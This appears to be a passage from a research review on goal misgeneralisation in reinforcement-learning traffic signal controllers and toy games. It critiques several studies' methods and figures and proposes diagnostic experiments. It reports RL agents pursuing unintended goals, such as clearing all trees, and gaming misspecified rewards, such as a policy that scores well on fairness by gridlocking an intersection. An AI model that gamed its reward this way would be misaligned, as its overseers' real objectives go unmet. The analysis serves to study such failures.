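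The monster game fits Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation fairly well. The definition concerns behaviour, and after training the agents kept their skills but favoured shields when shields were useless. A better version of the objection is that the agents carried over their estimate of what shields were worth from grids with monsters to grids without them. This is probably right, but it explains how the wrong goal arose and does not rule one out.

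The tree game is a less clear case. Shah and colleagues argue that even a system that never stops learning can be in a "test" situation, if everything it has experienced so far counts as its training data. Until the peak, the agent had always been unskilled enough that getting better at chopping increased its reward. Its experience was therefore consistent with a range of goals, from harvesting sustainably to chopping as fast as possible, and at the peak its behaviour was too close to chopping as fast as possible.

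One alternative explanation is that training discounted future rewards too heavily. If an agent always leaves the last tree and chops each new one as it appears, it gets a tree about every 11.5 steps, ignoring walking time. With a discount factor of 0.99, those future trees are worth about 8.6, compared with 1 for chopping the last tree now. With a factor of 0.9, they are worth only 0.78, and clearing the grid would be the better choice. But the agent later learned to spare trees under the same training, so that training evidently rewarded restraint, and deforestation was a mistake by its standard.

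It is unclear whether the agent at its peak was capable of sustainable harvesting, which Shah and colleagues' definition requires. It could chop trees and leave them alone, but it may have lacked the skill of knowing when to do each. The long recovery might be a sign of this, but it does not show how much useful experience the agent needed, because bare grids provide almost nothing to learn from. If all 256 copies of the grid were bare, a new tree would appear in one of them only about every 3,900 steps.

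A fine-tuning experiment could settle whether this policy had a wrong goal or had not fully learned how trees regrow. Researchers could copy the policy at its peak, train it briefly on grids that start with different numbers of trees, and compare its progress with that of an untrained network. If it learned sustainable harvesting much faster, it would meet the capability condition, and "wrong goal" would be a fair description. Shah and colleagues report no such experiment. Their data show that a policy can competently create the conditions in which it fails, but not which explanation is right for this one.

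This failure can do harm even if it is described as slow learning. When the minimum regrowth rate was zero, the agent still cut down every tree and could never recover. A traffic signal could usually recover overnight, because most queues clear when demand falls. But with its weights frozen, it would learn nothing from the first bad day and could repeat the mistake on the next.

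## Traffic simulations that change the demand at one intersection

Researchers can change the demand in a traffic simulation while keeping the road layout, drivers and signal rules the same, but for years they seldom did. In their 2022 review, Wang, Abdulhai and Sanner observed that most recent work on learned signal controllers did not focus on generalisation. They cited a 2021 study by Jaggi and colleagues, which found that such controllers may not handle demand far from the training pattern. Several later studies changed the demand at a single intersection, where no neighbouring signal complicates the result. These studies measured delay, waiting time or travel time, but none tested which goal a policy was pursuing.

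### Training on one demand pattern or three

Kwesiga and colleagues trained one version of their eight-movement controller only on demand pattern A and another on patterns A, B and C. For the second version, parallel simulations ran different patterns and sent their experience to a shared network. The one-pattern controller's reward levelled off before 500 simulated hours, while the three-pattern controller's took about 1,250.

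The researchers first tested both controllers on pattern A, running each one ten times for two hours and ignoring the first 15 minutes of each run. Both had lower average delay on all eight movements than an actuated signal tuned for that pattern. The reductions were smallest for through traffic on the main street (11% to 14%) and reached 32% for through traffic on the cross street. Training on three patterns reduced these gains only slightly, most clearly on southbound left turns, where delay fell by 23% instead of 30%.

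Patterns D, E and F were new to both controllers, and the researchers retuned the actuated signal for each pattern. On D, the one-pattern controller made eastbound through traffic and eastbound left turns wait longer than the actuated signal did. The three-pattern controller beat the actuated signal on most movements, including those two, but was slightly worse on northbound and southbound left turns. On E, both controllers beat the actuated signal on most movements, but not on westbound through traffic. On F, the three-pattern controller did much better than the one-pattern controller on the busier movements, such as left turns from the main street and through traffic on the cross street.

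Kwesiga and colleagues conclude that diverse training makes a controller robust. Their measure of how much the patterns differ suggests a narrower explanation.

### How far apart the patterns are

The researchers compare patterns using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which comes from image processing. It equals 1 for identical patterns, so 1 − SSIM measures dissimilarity. In its standard form, leaving out two small constants that prevent division by zero, the index is

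SSIM = [2·m₁·m₂ / (m₁² + m₂²)] × [2c / (v₁ + v₂)]

where m₁ and m₂ are the average volumes in the two patterns, v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the volumes, and c is their covariance, which is high when the same movements are busy in both.

Suppose four movements carry 100, 200, 300 and 400 vehicles an hour. If the volumes change to 200, 100, 400 and 300, the mean and variance stay the same, but the covariance falls from 12,500 to 7,500. SSIM is then 0.6 and the dissimilarity 0.4. If every volume doubles instead, SSIM is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the dissimilarity is 0.36. The two changes get similar scores, although the first requires a different split of green time and the second may bring more traffic than the junction can carry. The index also does not account for which movements can share a green light.

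The next table sets the distance from each test pattern to the nearest training pattern beside the test results.

| Test pattern | Distance from A | Distance from nearest of A, B and C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.603 | 0.349 (B) | Three-pattern controller clearly better |
| E | 0.216 | 0.205 (C) | About equal |
| F | 0.455 | 0.347 (B and C) | Three-pattern controller better on busy movements |

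The three-pattern controller did better only where its training included a pattern much closer to the test pattern. On E, where the extra patterns were hardly any closer, the two controllers performed about equally. Both may do well near any pattern they have trained on. Training on several patterns may also teach a more general rule, but this experiment cannot separate that effect from wider coverage. A third controller trained only on B would help separate them, because its training would be as close to D as the three-pattern controller's but would include only one pattern. D and F are also only 0.103 apart, so the test on F nearly repeats the test on D.

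Both controllers faced the same traffic under D, so the three-pattern controller's results show that the one-pattern controller could have avoided some of its eastbound delay. Nobody trained a controller on D itself, so it is unclear how much better either could have done. *SelectLight* (2026), a study of road networks, does compare each transferred controller with one trained on the target demand.

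Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency and Equity are Both Essential*, provide better evidence for training on varied traffic. They trained a policy on 20-minute episodes with random total volumes of up to 6,000 vehicles an hour, divided randomly among 12 lanes. They then tested it on 150 new one-hour episodes against conventional controllers whose settings they had optimised for each episode. The single policy still did best overall. Its advantage over max-pressure control could exceed 20% at medium volumes but was small in very light or saturated traffic.

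The researchers generated those test episodes much like the training episodes, so the result is stronger evidence of good performance within a wide training distribution than outside it. They also tested a policy on a full day of measured traffic at an intersection in Freiburg, Germany. The intersection had a different layout, so they trained a new policy for it, using only random demand. Average travel time was nearly 30% lower than under the conventional controllers, even though the researchers had tuned those controllers to that day's traffic.

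### Why quiet left turns wait longer

The northbound and southbound left turns that did slightly worse under pattern D carried only 60 vehicles an hour each. Kwesiga and colleagues explain that this happened because the reward counts every vehicle's delay, which gives little weight to movements with few vehicles. Stopping busier traffic to serve one left-turning vehicle a minute can add more delay than it saves.

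The longer wait is consistent with the intended goal, so it is not evidence of a proxy goal or of lost skill. Engineers who object to it would need to change the reward or set a limit on waiting.

This reward already gives some protection because, at each decision, it counts a vehicle's total delay so far. One vehicle that has waited 90 seconds therefore counts as much as three that have each waited 30. That may be why the left turns were only slightly worse than under the actuated signal.

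Other rewards offer less protection. Yan and colleagues consider a reward of 1 for each vehicle that gets through. If the north–south road is saturated and the east–west road is quiet, the controller gets the most reward by keeping north–south green indefinitely. They replaced the 1 with T^η, where T is the vehicle's travel time in seconds and η is an "equity factor". With η = 0.25, the reward is 2 for a vehicle that took 16 seconds and 4 for one that took 256 seconds, so the controller gets more reward for releasing a driver who has waited a long time. A factor of 0 worked better than a factor of 1 in light traffic and worse in dense traffic, and 0.25 gave the best results across the range.

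### A controller built to adapt

The controllers above kept their weights fixed when demand changed. MetaLight, which Zang and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead retrains briefly for each new scenario. During its initial training, copies of a DQN-style network start from shared weights and learn individual traffic scenarios. The program then adjusts the shared weights so that a few updates on a new scenario will work well, and the two steps repeat. Given some recorded traffic from a new scenario, the trained network can adapt in about 2 minutes, whereas training a new controller takes about 2 hours.

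Taschin and colleagues tested MetaLight at one simulated intersection under demand that departed from the training patterns. They made 25 training scenarios from five base patterns by scaling total traffic up or down by as much as 20% and randomly varying each movement. Three test scenarios changed the mix of movements more than the training scenarios did. Two others kept the mix closer to training but raised total traffic by 30%.

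To measure the change in mix, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which they call KL distance. If P(i) is the share of vehicles making movement i, then

KL = Σ P_train(i) × log(P_train(i) / P_test(i))

At the constructed junction, the training demand of 900 and 300 vehicles an hour gives shares of 0.75 and 0.25. Swapping the demand reverses the shares, so with natural logarithms the distance is

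0.75 × log(0.75/0.25) + 0.25 × log(0.25/0.75) = 0.82 − 0.27 = 0.55

The overload of 1,400 and 700 vehicles an hour has a KL distance of only 0.02 from the training demand, although total traffic is 75% higher. KL distance depends only on shares of total traffic, so unlike SSIM, it would be zero if every volume doubled.

The researchers compared MetaLight with a controller retrained for each scenario and with an ordinary controller that did not adapt. Average travel times, in seconds, were:

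| Scenario | Main change | MetaLight | Retrained | Not adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mix | 97 | 79 | 85 |
| 2 | Mix | 96 | 85 | 83 |
| 3 | Mix | 101 | 96 | 106 |
| 4 | Volume | 116 | 110 | 124 |
| 5 | Volume | 153 | 147 | 245 |

MetaLight's travel times were 22% longer than the retrained controller's in Scenario 1, 12% longer in Scenario 2 and about 4% to 5% longer in the other three. Scenario 1 had a KL distance of 0.209 from the average training pattern. Taschin and colleagues report that MetaLight's performance was stable up to a distance of about 0.12 and worsened beyond it.

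Their text and tables are inconsistent about the controller that did not adapt. They describe its performance as poor, with travel times 7% to 66% longer, but in the table it had the shortest travel time of the three controllers in Scenario 2 and a shorter one than MetaLight in Scenario 1. They also say it was trained for Scenario 1 and then used in the other four. If so, it should have matched the retrained controller in Scenario 1, but the table gives 85 seconds for one and 79 for the other.

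The table therefore shows more mixed results than the text describes. Compared with no adaptation, brief adaptation lengthened travel times in two of the three scenarios with a new mix. It shortened them in both scenarios with heavier traffic, by 92 seconds per vehicle in Scenario 5.

### Morning, midday and evening in Utah

Taschin and colleagues also used measured volumes from an intersection in Orem, Utah. They trained on the morning peak in one experiment and on the midday peak in the other. The columns of their results tables carry only scenario numbers, which appear to follow the order of the day:

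| Training period | Controller | Morning | Midday | Evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | MetaLight | 75 | 68 | 96 |
| Morning | RL with adaptation | 76 | 82 | 87 |
| Morning | RL with no adaptation | 79 | 71 | 102 |
| Midday | MetaLight | 61 | 63 | 90 |
| Midday | RL with adaptation | 65 | 62 | 89 |
| Midday | RL with no adaptation | 77 | 71 | 85 |

According to the text, the controller that did not adapt performed best in the evening peak in both experiments. The table supports this only for midday training, with 85 seconds against 89 and 90 for the other two controllers. After morning training, it was the slowest of the three at 102 seconds.

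The researchers also say the evening peak is difficult because its distribution is very different from those of the other two periods. However, applying their formula to the hourly volumes they list gives a KL distance of only 0.08 from midday to evening, compared with 0.20 from midday to morning. The evening differs from midday mainly in volume (1,973 vehicles compared with 1,286), which KL distance ignores.

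The midday travel time for "RL with adaptation" was 82 seconds in one experiment and 62 in the other, although it should be about the same in both if the term again means a controller retrained for the period in question. This 20-second gap is larger than most of the differences between methods, and the tables don't show how much results varied between training runs, so small differences are hard to interpret. The gap also means that a retrained controller can be a poor substitute for the best possible one when estimating regret.

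### Weekends and busier days in Kuwait

In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, Yousef AlSaqabi found no comparable failure. The study simulates a real intersection on Kuwait's Second Ring Road, using hourly counts from sensors under the road. The controller trained with PPO on 24-hour episodes. It follows a fixed order of four phases and chooses only how long each green lasts, between 15 and 60 seconds.

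AlSaqabi tested a policy trained on normal demand after raising and lowering all volumes by 15%, and tested a policy trained only on weekdays on Friday and Saturday traffic. Average delays, in seconds per vehicle, were:

| Demand | Learned | Actuated | Fixed-time | Reduction against actuated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 27.2 | 41.5 | 50.7 | 34% |
| 15% lower | 26.3 | 35.8 | 43.3 | 26% |
| 15% higher | 29.4 | 46.8 | 52.1 | 37% |
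| Friday | 25.9 | 34.7 | 44.5 | 25% |
| Saturday | 26.6 | 40.2 | 48.6 | 34% |

The learned controller's delay changed little under any of these conditions. Its advantage over the actuated signal was smallest on Friday, but the actuated signal also performed better that day, so the smaller gap does not show that the learned controller handled Friday traffic badly. The study did not include a controller trained on weekend traffic, which would have been a better comparison.

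These were also fairly mild tests. Scaling all volumes by 15% leaves the mix unchanged, and weekend peaks were lower than those in training. The actuated controller in the comparison was simpler than the one Kwesiga and colleagues used. It sets the length of each green in proportion to the queue, from 15 seconds with no queue to 60 seconds with 50 or more vehicles, instead of ending the green when a gap appears in the traffic. AlSaqabi chose the 50-vehicle threshold by searching for the lowest delay over a full day, but does not report retuning it for each demand condition. Results varied by less than 0.5% across five random seeds, but AlSaqabi lists these as evaluation seeds, so the small variation may not show how much separately trained policies would differ.

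The fixed phase order also limits the harm a wrong goal could cause. Even if a policy gave the other three phases their full 60 seconds, every movement would get another green within 192 seconds, including yellow periods. Kwesiga and colleagues' controller chooses which phases to serve, so it could leave a street waiting longer.

The largest rise in delay in the Kuwait study came from changing the reward. The normal reward counts vehicles served and subtracts penalties for queues and waiting time. When AlSaqabi removed both penalties and trained a new policy, average delay across the normal, lighter and heavier demand rose from 27.8 to 76.6 seconds, well above the 49.1 seconds of the fixed-time signal. In the main test, all three controllers had served almost exactly the same number of vehicles over the day, so that count is a poor measure of how long vehicles waited, and rewarding it alone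 is a case of reward misspecification.

### Two new patterns at several junctions

In *BEVLight*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested four established reinforcement learning controllers on two demand patterns held back from training. Eight of their test settings, across six junctions, changed only the demand. All four controllers had much lower average waiting times than fixed-time control in every setting. But UniTSA did worse than max-pressure control in all eight settings, while the other three controllers did better than max-pressure in five or six.

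Averages over two patterns can hide a failure on one of them. In one setting, the controller AttendLight had an average waiting time of 10.28 seconds with a standard deviation of 4.90. With only two results, these figures imply averages of about 6.8 seconds on one pattern and 13.7 on the other. Max-pressure's were about 8.2 and 12.2. If the same pattern was harder for both, AttendLight did better than max-pressure on the easier pattern and worse on the harder one, although their overall averages were nearly equal. Wang, Cai and colleagues do not give results on the training patterns, so the table does not show how much performance any controller lost.

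### What would separate the explanations

Two searches of the preprint server arXiv in December 2026 found no traffic study that tests for goal misgeneralisation. Such a study may exist, because the searches did not cover work on automated driving or journal articles without preprints. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) isolates causes of failure by changing sensors, signal delays, driver behaviour and rewards separately, but it keeps demand the same and measures performance rather than goals.

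The failures in this section could have any of the three causes considered at the constructed junction: a proxy goal, a fixed habit, or confusion in unfamiliar traffic. For example, the eastbound delays under Kwesiga and colleagues' pattern D might occur because the one-pattern controller learned the goal of keeping down whichever queues mattered most under pattern A. It might instead be repeating an order of phases and green lengths that suited A, or the eastbound counts might be so unfamiliar that its choices no longer make sense. Kwesiga and colleagues write that the controller failed to adapt its phase sequence and timing, which sounds like a habit, but delays alone can't confirm this.

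The controller's decisions could help show whether it has a fixed habit, has a proxy goal or is confused. Its input is only ten lane counts and eight phase timers, so researchers could keep the timers fixed, raise the eastbound count from 5 vehicles to 25, and measure how the probability of an eastbound green changes. They could then do the same for the movements that were busy under A. A controller with a fixed habit would hardly react to either change. One with a proxy goal would react strongly to the movements it favours and weakly to the eastbound queue. In a confused controller, the probabilities would rise and fall with no consistent pattern. If the controller's choices looked purposeful, researchers could test this further by freeing some green time, as at the constructed junction.

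MetaLight's 22% shortfall in Scenario 1 probably has a different cause. Taschin and colleagues suggest that a few updates are not enough to correct the network's estimates of future reward. Each update relies on the network's current estimate for the next state, so new information reaches earlier states only gradually. In a separate experiment, they found that travel times improved slightly with up to three updates and then got worse, which only partly supports their explanation.

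Comparing the network's estimates with the actual returns in simulation would directly test their accuracy. Large errors with no consistent pattern would suggest confusion. If the network's choices barely changed during adaptation and did not depend on the queues, a fixed habit would be more likely. Evidence for a proxy goal would require the adapted controller to keep favouring the same movements across several new traffic mixes, even when this increased total delay.

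MetaLight was still 22% behind after a little tuning in the new scenario. Under Shah and colleagues' capability condition, this is some evidence against MetaLight having learned a wrong goal, although better tuning might have closed the gap.

The unadapted controller's 245 seconds in Scenario 5 is the largest failure in Taschin and colleagues' tables. Switching phases too often could explain it, even if the controller served every movement fairly. Suppose it changes phase after every 10 seconds of green and loses 5 seconds each time. It can then use 67% of the hour for green, which is enough if training demand needs 60%. With 30% more traffic, demand needs 78%, and queues grow. Greens of 20 seconds would provide 80% and prevent this.

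Researchers could check whether this happened using logs of green times. A controller with a fixed habit would switch as often in Scenario 5 as in lighter traffic. A controller with a proxy goal would keep some queues short while others grew, and this pattern would persist if researchers changed which movements were busiest. A confused controller would switch irregularly, especially once queues grew longer than those in training.

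Researchers would also need to count the vehicles left waiting. Yan and colleagues noticed that some poor policies early in training kept the same light green, so some vehicles got through quickly while the others were stuck. Their travel-time measure counted only the vehicles that got through. Taschin and colleagues acknowledge that travel time can mislead in this way, but consider it safe in their study because their reward penalises queues and an optimal policy would not let queues grow. That argument does not apply to a policy that is no longer optimal because demand has changed.

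A more readable version of the policy could make a standing preference easier to find. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers*, imitate a trained network with a short formula that scores each phase:

score = f(traffic) + β

The first term depends on current traffic, while β is a constant for each phase at each intersection. The signal gives green to the phase with the highest score, so a large β for one phase would mean that the imitation favours it regardless of the queues. Xie and colleagues used the constants to match the network's decisions more closely, not to look for wrong goals. They varied demand only by shifting each vehicle's departure by up to 60 seconds. To look for wrong goals, researchers would need to fit the formula under the original demand and again under a pattern such as D, and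 check that it reproduced the network's choices in both.

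## Benchmarks across many intersections and conditions

Kwesiga and colleagues tested their controllers on six demand patterns at a single intersection. A city can have hundreds of signals with different layouts and volumes, and a learning method that works well at one may do badly at another. Several benchmarks now test methods across many intersections or many kinds of change, but they leave gaps. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, AlSaqabi lists insufficient testing of demand changes among the field's recurring problems.

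### Six methods at 164 intersections

Researchers used to compare signal controllers at one or a few intersections, often without saying why they had picked those intersections. Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*, examined how much the results depended on that choice.

They took six methods from RESCO, an existing benchmark for signal control. Four of them learn: IDQN and IPPO, which apply deep Q-learning and PPO to each signal independently, and two versions of MPLight, which builds on the idea of pressure from max-pressure control. The other two were max-pressure control itself and a tuned fixed-time plan. The researchers then built 164 intersection configurations from street maps and traffic counts for Salt Lake City. (Their appendix gives the number of intersections as 345, which may be the count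 before they merged similar ones.)

The score for configuration i is a ratio:

sᵢ = average delay under the method / average delay under an untuned fixed-time plan

A score of 1 therefore matches the untuned plan, and lower is better. The overall score is a weighted average,

E = Σ pᵢ sᵢ

where pᵢ reflects how often that kind of intersection occurs in the city.

At a single intersection in Ingolstadt, Germany, included in RESCO, IPPO scored 0.84, meaning 16% less delay than the untuned plan. Across the Salt Lake City configurations it scored 1.7, or about 70% more delay than the untuned plan, which was the worst result of the six methods. The tuned fixed-time plan and max-pressure control did best, well ahead of all four learned methods.

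IPPO could have won at some intersections despite its average of 1.7. For example, scores of 0.8 at four-fifths of intersections, by weight, and 5.3 at the rest would give the same average. The learned methods' actual scores varied much more between configurations than those of the two conventional methods.

The researchers trained a separate model for each configuration and tested it on that same configuration, so the study measures how reliably a learning method produces a good policy. None of the poor scores can be failures of transfer or goal misgeneralisation, because both require a difference between training and deployment.

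Jayawardana and colleagues suggest two reasons why a method might work in one configuration and not in another. First, some configurations are harder to learn. In a simple task where a simulated quadcopter flies through obstacles, training got stuck in two of five versions of the course, and the quadcopter crashed into the same obstacle each time. Second, designers may have adjusted a method to the configuration they happened to use. In a task where a motor swings a pendulum upright, the reward penalises force, and a penalty that suits a light pendulum may be too large for a heavy one, which would make the reward wrong for the heavy pendulum.

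They found the same pattern in cartpole, a standard exercise in which a moving cart balances a pole. All four algorithms they tried scored perfectly on the usual version. Across 576 combinations of gravity, force, masses and pole length, the best of them, PPO, solved only 61% perfectly. Some of those combinations may be impossible for any policy, so the other 39% may not all be regret.

The comparison also favoured the tuned fixed-time plan, because the researchers derived traffic volumes from annual averages and did not test a plan tuned for one demand pattern on another. They warn against treating their results as evidence against reinforcement learning for signal control. The algorithms date from 2021 or earlier, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the lesson about choosing a single test intersection still applies.

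### One driving policy for a whole city

Training a new model for every intersection does not show whether one policy can handle them all. *IntersectionZoo* (Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues, 2024) addresses this question with a different task, fuel-saving driving. The traffic lights follow fixed timings, and a learned policy controls the acceleration of some cars. The aim is to reduce carbon dioxide emissions from all vehicles, including those with human drivers, with little effect on travel time.

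The benchmark contains 16,334 simulated intersections in ten US cities, from 282 in Salt Lake City to 4,276 in Los Angeles. Each can be simulated in four seasons, with at least four shares of controlled cars, in peak or off-peak traffic, and with electric or combustion vehicles. That makes at least 64 variants of every intersection and more than a million scenarios in total.

In its simplest form, the reward for a controlled car at each step is

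r = v + α · [v < τ] + β · e

where v is the car's speed and e its emissions. The bracket equals 1 if the car is slower than a threshold τ, which counts as stopped, and 0 otherwise. The weights α and β set the penalties for stopping and for emissions. Users can replace these terms with averages over all vehicles, or mix the two.

One policy has to work throughout a city, so its inputs describe the scenario, including signal timing, temperature, lane length and speed limit, as well as the traffic immediately around the car. Traffic volume is not an input, so the policy can infer it only from nearby vehicles.

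Jayawardana and colleagues trained policies with four algorithms, including PPO and DDPG, a method for continuous actions such as acceleration. The policies controlled a third of the vehicles. The researchers trained each algorithm four times, for 5,000 simulated episodes per run, and kept the best policy. They compared emissions with those from a model of human driving, and set a policy's benefit to zero wherever fewer vehicles got through the intersection.

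They ran three kinds of test:

| Test | Training | Testing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same city | Salt Lake City (282 intersections) or Atlanta (621) | The same city | All four algorithms failed in many cases, DDPG in the fewest |
| New combinations | Generated intersections, with some combinations of features left out | Only the combinations left out | Human driving better than PPO and DDPG in almost all cases |
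| New city | Salt Lake City | Atlanta | PPO and DDPG both poor |

A failure here means higher emissions than human driving, lower throughput, or both. The researchers report histograms of emission benefits but not overall failure rates.

The second test comes closest to a demand shift, because traffic volume was among the features that varied. Volume ranged from 100 to 600 vehicles an hour in training and from 400 to 500 in the test, which also used narrower ranges of lane length, speed limit, signal timing and lane layout. These values all lie within the training ranges, and only their combination was new. If training sampled each feature independently and uniformly, excluding the test combinations removed only about one intersection in 7,400. The policies must have trained on many intersections that closely resembled the test ones.

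Unfamiliarity is therefore a weak explanation for the failures. More likely, the policies were not very good at the training intersections either, as the first test suggests for Salt Lake City and Atlanta. The same doubt applies to the transfer to Atlanta, because a policy that already fails often in Salt Lake City has less performance to lose.

For the same reason, these results are poor evidence of goal misgeneralisation. Some of the failures might even come from the scoring. The reward has no direct term for throughput, so a policy could earn a good reward at an intersection and still have its benefit set to zero. Researchers could check this by comparing the rewards of failing and successful policies at each intersection.

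### Larger networks and heavier traffic

In *Improving the generalizability and robustness of large-scale traffic signal control*, Shi, Devailly and colleagues (2023) started from policies that worked well under ordinary demand. They trained these policies on small, randomly generated road networks and tested them on new networks without further training.

Their baseline, IGRL, represents signals, lanes and vehicles as points in a graph. Every signal shares the same network weights, so one policy can run on a map of any size. IGRL estimates the average return from each action, while a variant called DGRL estimates the whole distribution of possible returns. The researchers also combined the two in a controller called RGLight, which weights IGRL's estimates at 60% and DGRL's at 40%.

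One experiment doubled the demand on a network that none of the policies had trained on. The table shows total delay as a multiple of the delay under fixed-time control at the same demand.

| Controller | Normal demand | Doubled demand |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 0.48 | 1.53 |
| Independent DQN | 1.59 | 1.30 |
| IGRL | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| RGLight | 0.31 | 0.62 |

When demand doubled, the greedy rule's delay went from half that of fixed-time control to one and a half times as much. The rule moves to the next phase whenever more vehicles are stopped than moving on the approaches. In heavy traffic that condition would hold most of the time, so the rule probably switched far too often, although Shi and colleagues do not report how often it switched. The rule is written by hand and was not trained, so a controller can evidently go from good to bad when demand doubles without having learned a wrong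 goal.

Judging robustness by the change in score can be misleading, as the independent DQN controller shows. When demand doubled, its delay grew about fourfold while RGLight's grew tenfold, but RGLight still had less than half as much delay. The DQN controller's relative increase was smaller because its delay was already high before demand rose.

In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues varied demand and network size together, in 16 combinations. The networks were grids ranging from 2 by 2 to 8 by 8 junctions, and the arrival rate ranged from one vehicle every four seconds to two vehicles a second. Because the rate applied to the whole network, the same rate caused more congestion in a small grid than in a large one, so the effects of size and congestion are hard to separate.

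IGRL did better than DGRL in large networks with light traffic but worse in small networks with heavy traffic. The researchers suggest this is partly because small, crowded networks differed most from the training scenarios and DGRL's training method is less sensitive to extreme values. How often each controller changed phase may be a more concrete explanation. On a 2-by-2 grid with 1,800 vehicles an hour, the measured rates work out to one change per signal about every 9 seconds for IGRL, 17 for RGLight and 33 for DGRL. RGLight had the least delay. In a recording of this scenario, IGRL's frequent changes led to stop-and-go waves or gridlock, while DGRL held back busy traffic to let quieter lanes go.

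Frequent switching lets a signal respond quickly to each arriving car, but the time lost at every change matters more as demand rises. This would explain why the better method depends on the conditions, even if both controllers have the same goal of short queues. The switching rates are more informative than delay alone, but they don't show which movements each controller favoured, so a proxy goal is still possible.

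The scores from the 16 combinations can only be used to compare methods within a combination. For each combination, Shi and colleagues gave the method with the least delay a score of 0 and the one with the most a score of 10,000, and scored the others in proportion. Three methods with delays of 50, 51 and 52 seconds would get the same scores as three with delays of 50, 100 and 150. The scores cannot support the researchers' remark that all methods tend to do worse in small, busy networks, because the best method in each combination scores 0 however long its delay.

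Some rankings changed with the map and with missing data. The greedy rule had less delay than fixed-time control in a simulation of part of Manhattan, with 75 signals in a regular grid, but more delay on the irregular streets of Luxembourg. When 60% of the vehicle speeds and positions were missing in Luxembourg, IGRL fell behind fixed-time control, which uses no such data, while RGLight stayed slightly ahead.

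### Separating four kinds of mismatch

In *Sim2Signal*, published in September 2026, Al Rafi and colleagues separately varied many of the things that change at once when a policy moves from a simulator to a street. They trained DQN and PressLight controllers in one traffic simulator and used a second simulator in place of the real street. Their ten road networks, in the United States, Germany and China, have between 1 and 16 signals each. Before they introduced any mismatch, average travel times in the two simulators differed by at most 19 seconds.

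The benchmark has 33 settings and 18 remedies. The table summarises the results.

| Mismatch | What differs on the "street" | Effect without a remedy | Effect of remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action: delay | A chosen phase starts 20 to 60 seconds late | Largest median rise in travel time | Predicting traffic at the later moment removed most of the rise |
| Action: phase rules | Rules forbid some phase changes | Among the smallest rises | Reliable improvement |
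| Observation | Detectors are noisy, broken or short-ranged | Median rise of 69 to 322 seconds, depending on the fault | Better on average, worse in some cases |
| Transition | Drivers accelerate, brake and keep their distance differently | Between the extremes | Better on average, worse in some cases |
| Reward | The city judges the signal by a different objective | Always below a policy trained on that objective | One method of three improved on no remedy |

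Across all networks and severities, broken detectors added a median of 69 seconds for the DQN controllers, noisy detectors added 102, short-ranged detectors added 322, and a mixture of all three faults added 252.

Delay caused the most harm but was also the easiest problem to fix, whereas remedies for broken detectors often made things worse. At a single intersection in Cologne with half the detectors broken, travel time under the DQN controller rose by 60 seconds without any remedy and by 171 to 398 seconds with each of the six remedies.

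Delays may be easier to handle than broken detectors because the controller can still estimate what it needs. Under a delay, it has data on the current traffic and the phases it has already requested, so it can estimate the traffic at the time its next choice takes effect. Two of the remedies do this, and they worked well even when the actual delay was up to three times the assumed delay. A broken detector reads zero, as it would for an empty lane, and the controller may be unable to infer the missing queue from the other readings.

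Training in the changed conditions was not enough by itself. One method trained with the delay but chose its actions using only the current traffic, and it recovered little of the lost performance. The same would apply to a demand shift that the controller cannot detect from its inputs.

Domain randomisation often produces a compromise, because a single policy has to work in every training condition. Methods that estimate what has changed let the policy respond to the actual condition, which is a plausible reason they tended to do better. For faulty observations, a network that reconstructs the true readings from the corrupted ones had the lowest median loss.

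The tendency has clear exceptions. Domain randomisation recovered the most under phase rules, once the researchers also blocked forbidden choices, and when driving behaviour changed, it did about as well as estimating that behaviour. Its effect also varied widely between intersections. With the same level of detector noise, it cut the average rise in travel time from 1,331 seconds to 17 at an intersection in Bullhead City, Arizona, but increased it from 12 to 55 at one in Ingolstadt. The researchers used only one random seed, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

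The training and test simulators use the same demand, so none of the settings is a demand shift. The "light load" and "heavy load" settings refer to how heavily loaded the vehicles are, not the amount of traffic. In both, drivers accelerate more slowly and leave larger gaps than in training. The two settings differ only in the pause before a vehicle starts moving, which is 0.5 seconds for light loads and 0.75 seconds for heavy ones. Slower vehicles reduce how much traffic can get through a green light, so the result may resemble heavier demand, but the number of drivers wanting each movement stays the same.

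In one setting, the controller trains on its usual reward, but the test gives four times as much weight to near-collisions as to queues. A policy that does badly on this test may be pursuing exactly the goal it was trained on, so this reward mismatch is not goal misgeneralisation either. The one successful remedy estimated the new weights from the scores of trial runs. It could also fall back on the original policy if retraining did not help, which gave it an advantage by design.

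While designing these objectives, Al Rafi and colleagues found a case of reward misspecification. Their first fairness measure compared how many vehicles had got through from each approach. In gridlock, hardly any vehicles get through from any approach, so a policy that blocked the whole intersection scored better than one that treated the approaches fairly. They corrected this by adding a penalty for waiting time.

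Successful remedies do not show that the original policies already had the necessary skills, because a remedy could use up to 300 more episodes, compared with 200 in the original training. Whether the policies already had those skills matters under Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation.

### Rare failures behind a good average

Testing across many conditions can reverse the ranking of two methods, as it did for IPPO and the greedy rule. But averaging the results over those conditions can hide the failures that matter most when demand changes.

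Suppose two hypothetical controllers are scored as in the Salt Lake City study, with configurations weighted by frequency. The first scores 0.9 in every configuration. The second scores 0.8 in configurations that make up 98% of the weight and 5.8 in the other 2%, where the main flow comes from an unusual direction. Both average 0.9. If a road closure raises the share of those unusual configurations to half, the first controller still averages 0.9, but the second averages 3.3. Weighting by frequency is reasonable for estimating delay in present traffic, but it gives the least weight to the configurations that would distinguish a proxy goal from the intended one.

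Jayawardana and colleagues recommend publishing the spread of scores across configurations as well as the average. Another option is to report each demand pattern separately. *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* tests each controller ten times on each of 11 groups of training demand and on a twelfth pattern that the controller did not train on. In a simulation of Monaco, the twelfth pattern is the city's real demand.

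Separate scores would show where the second invented controller fails, but not why. It might be keeping one street's queue short by letting the others grow, or switching the signals too often for the heavier flow.

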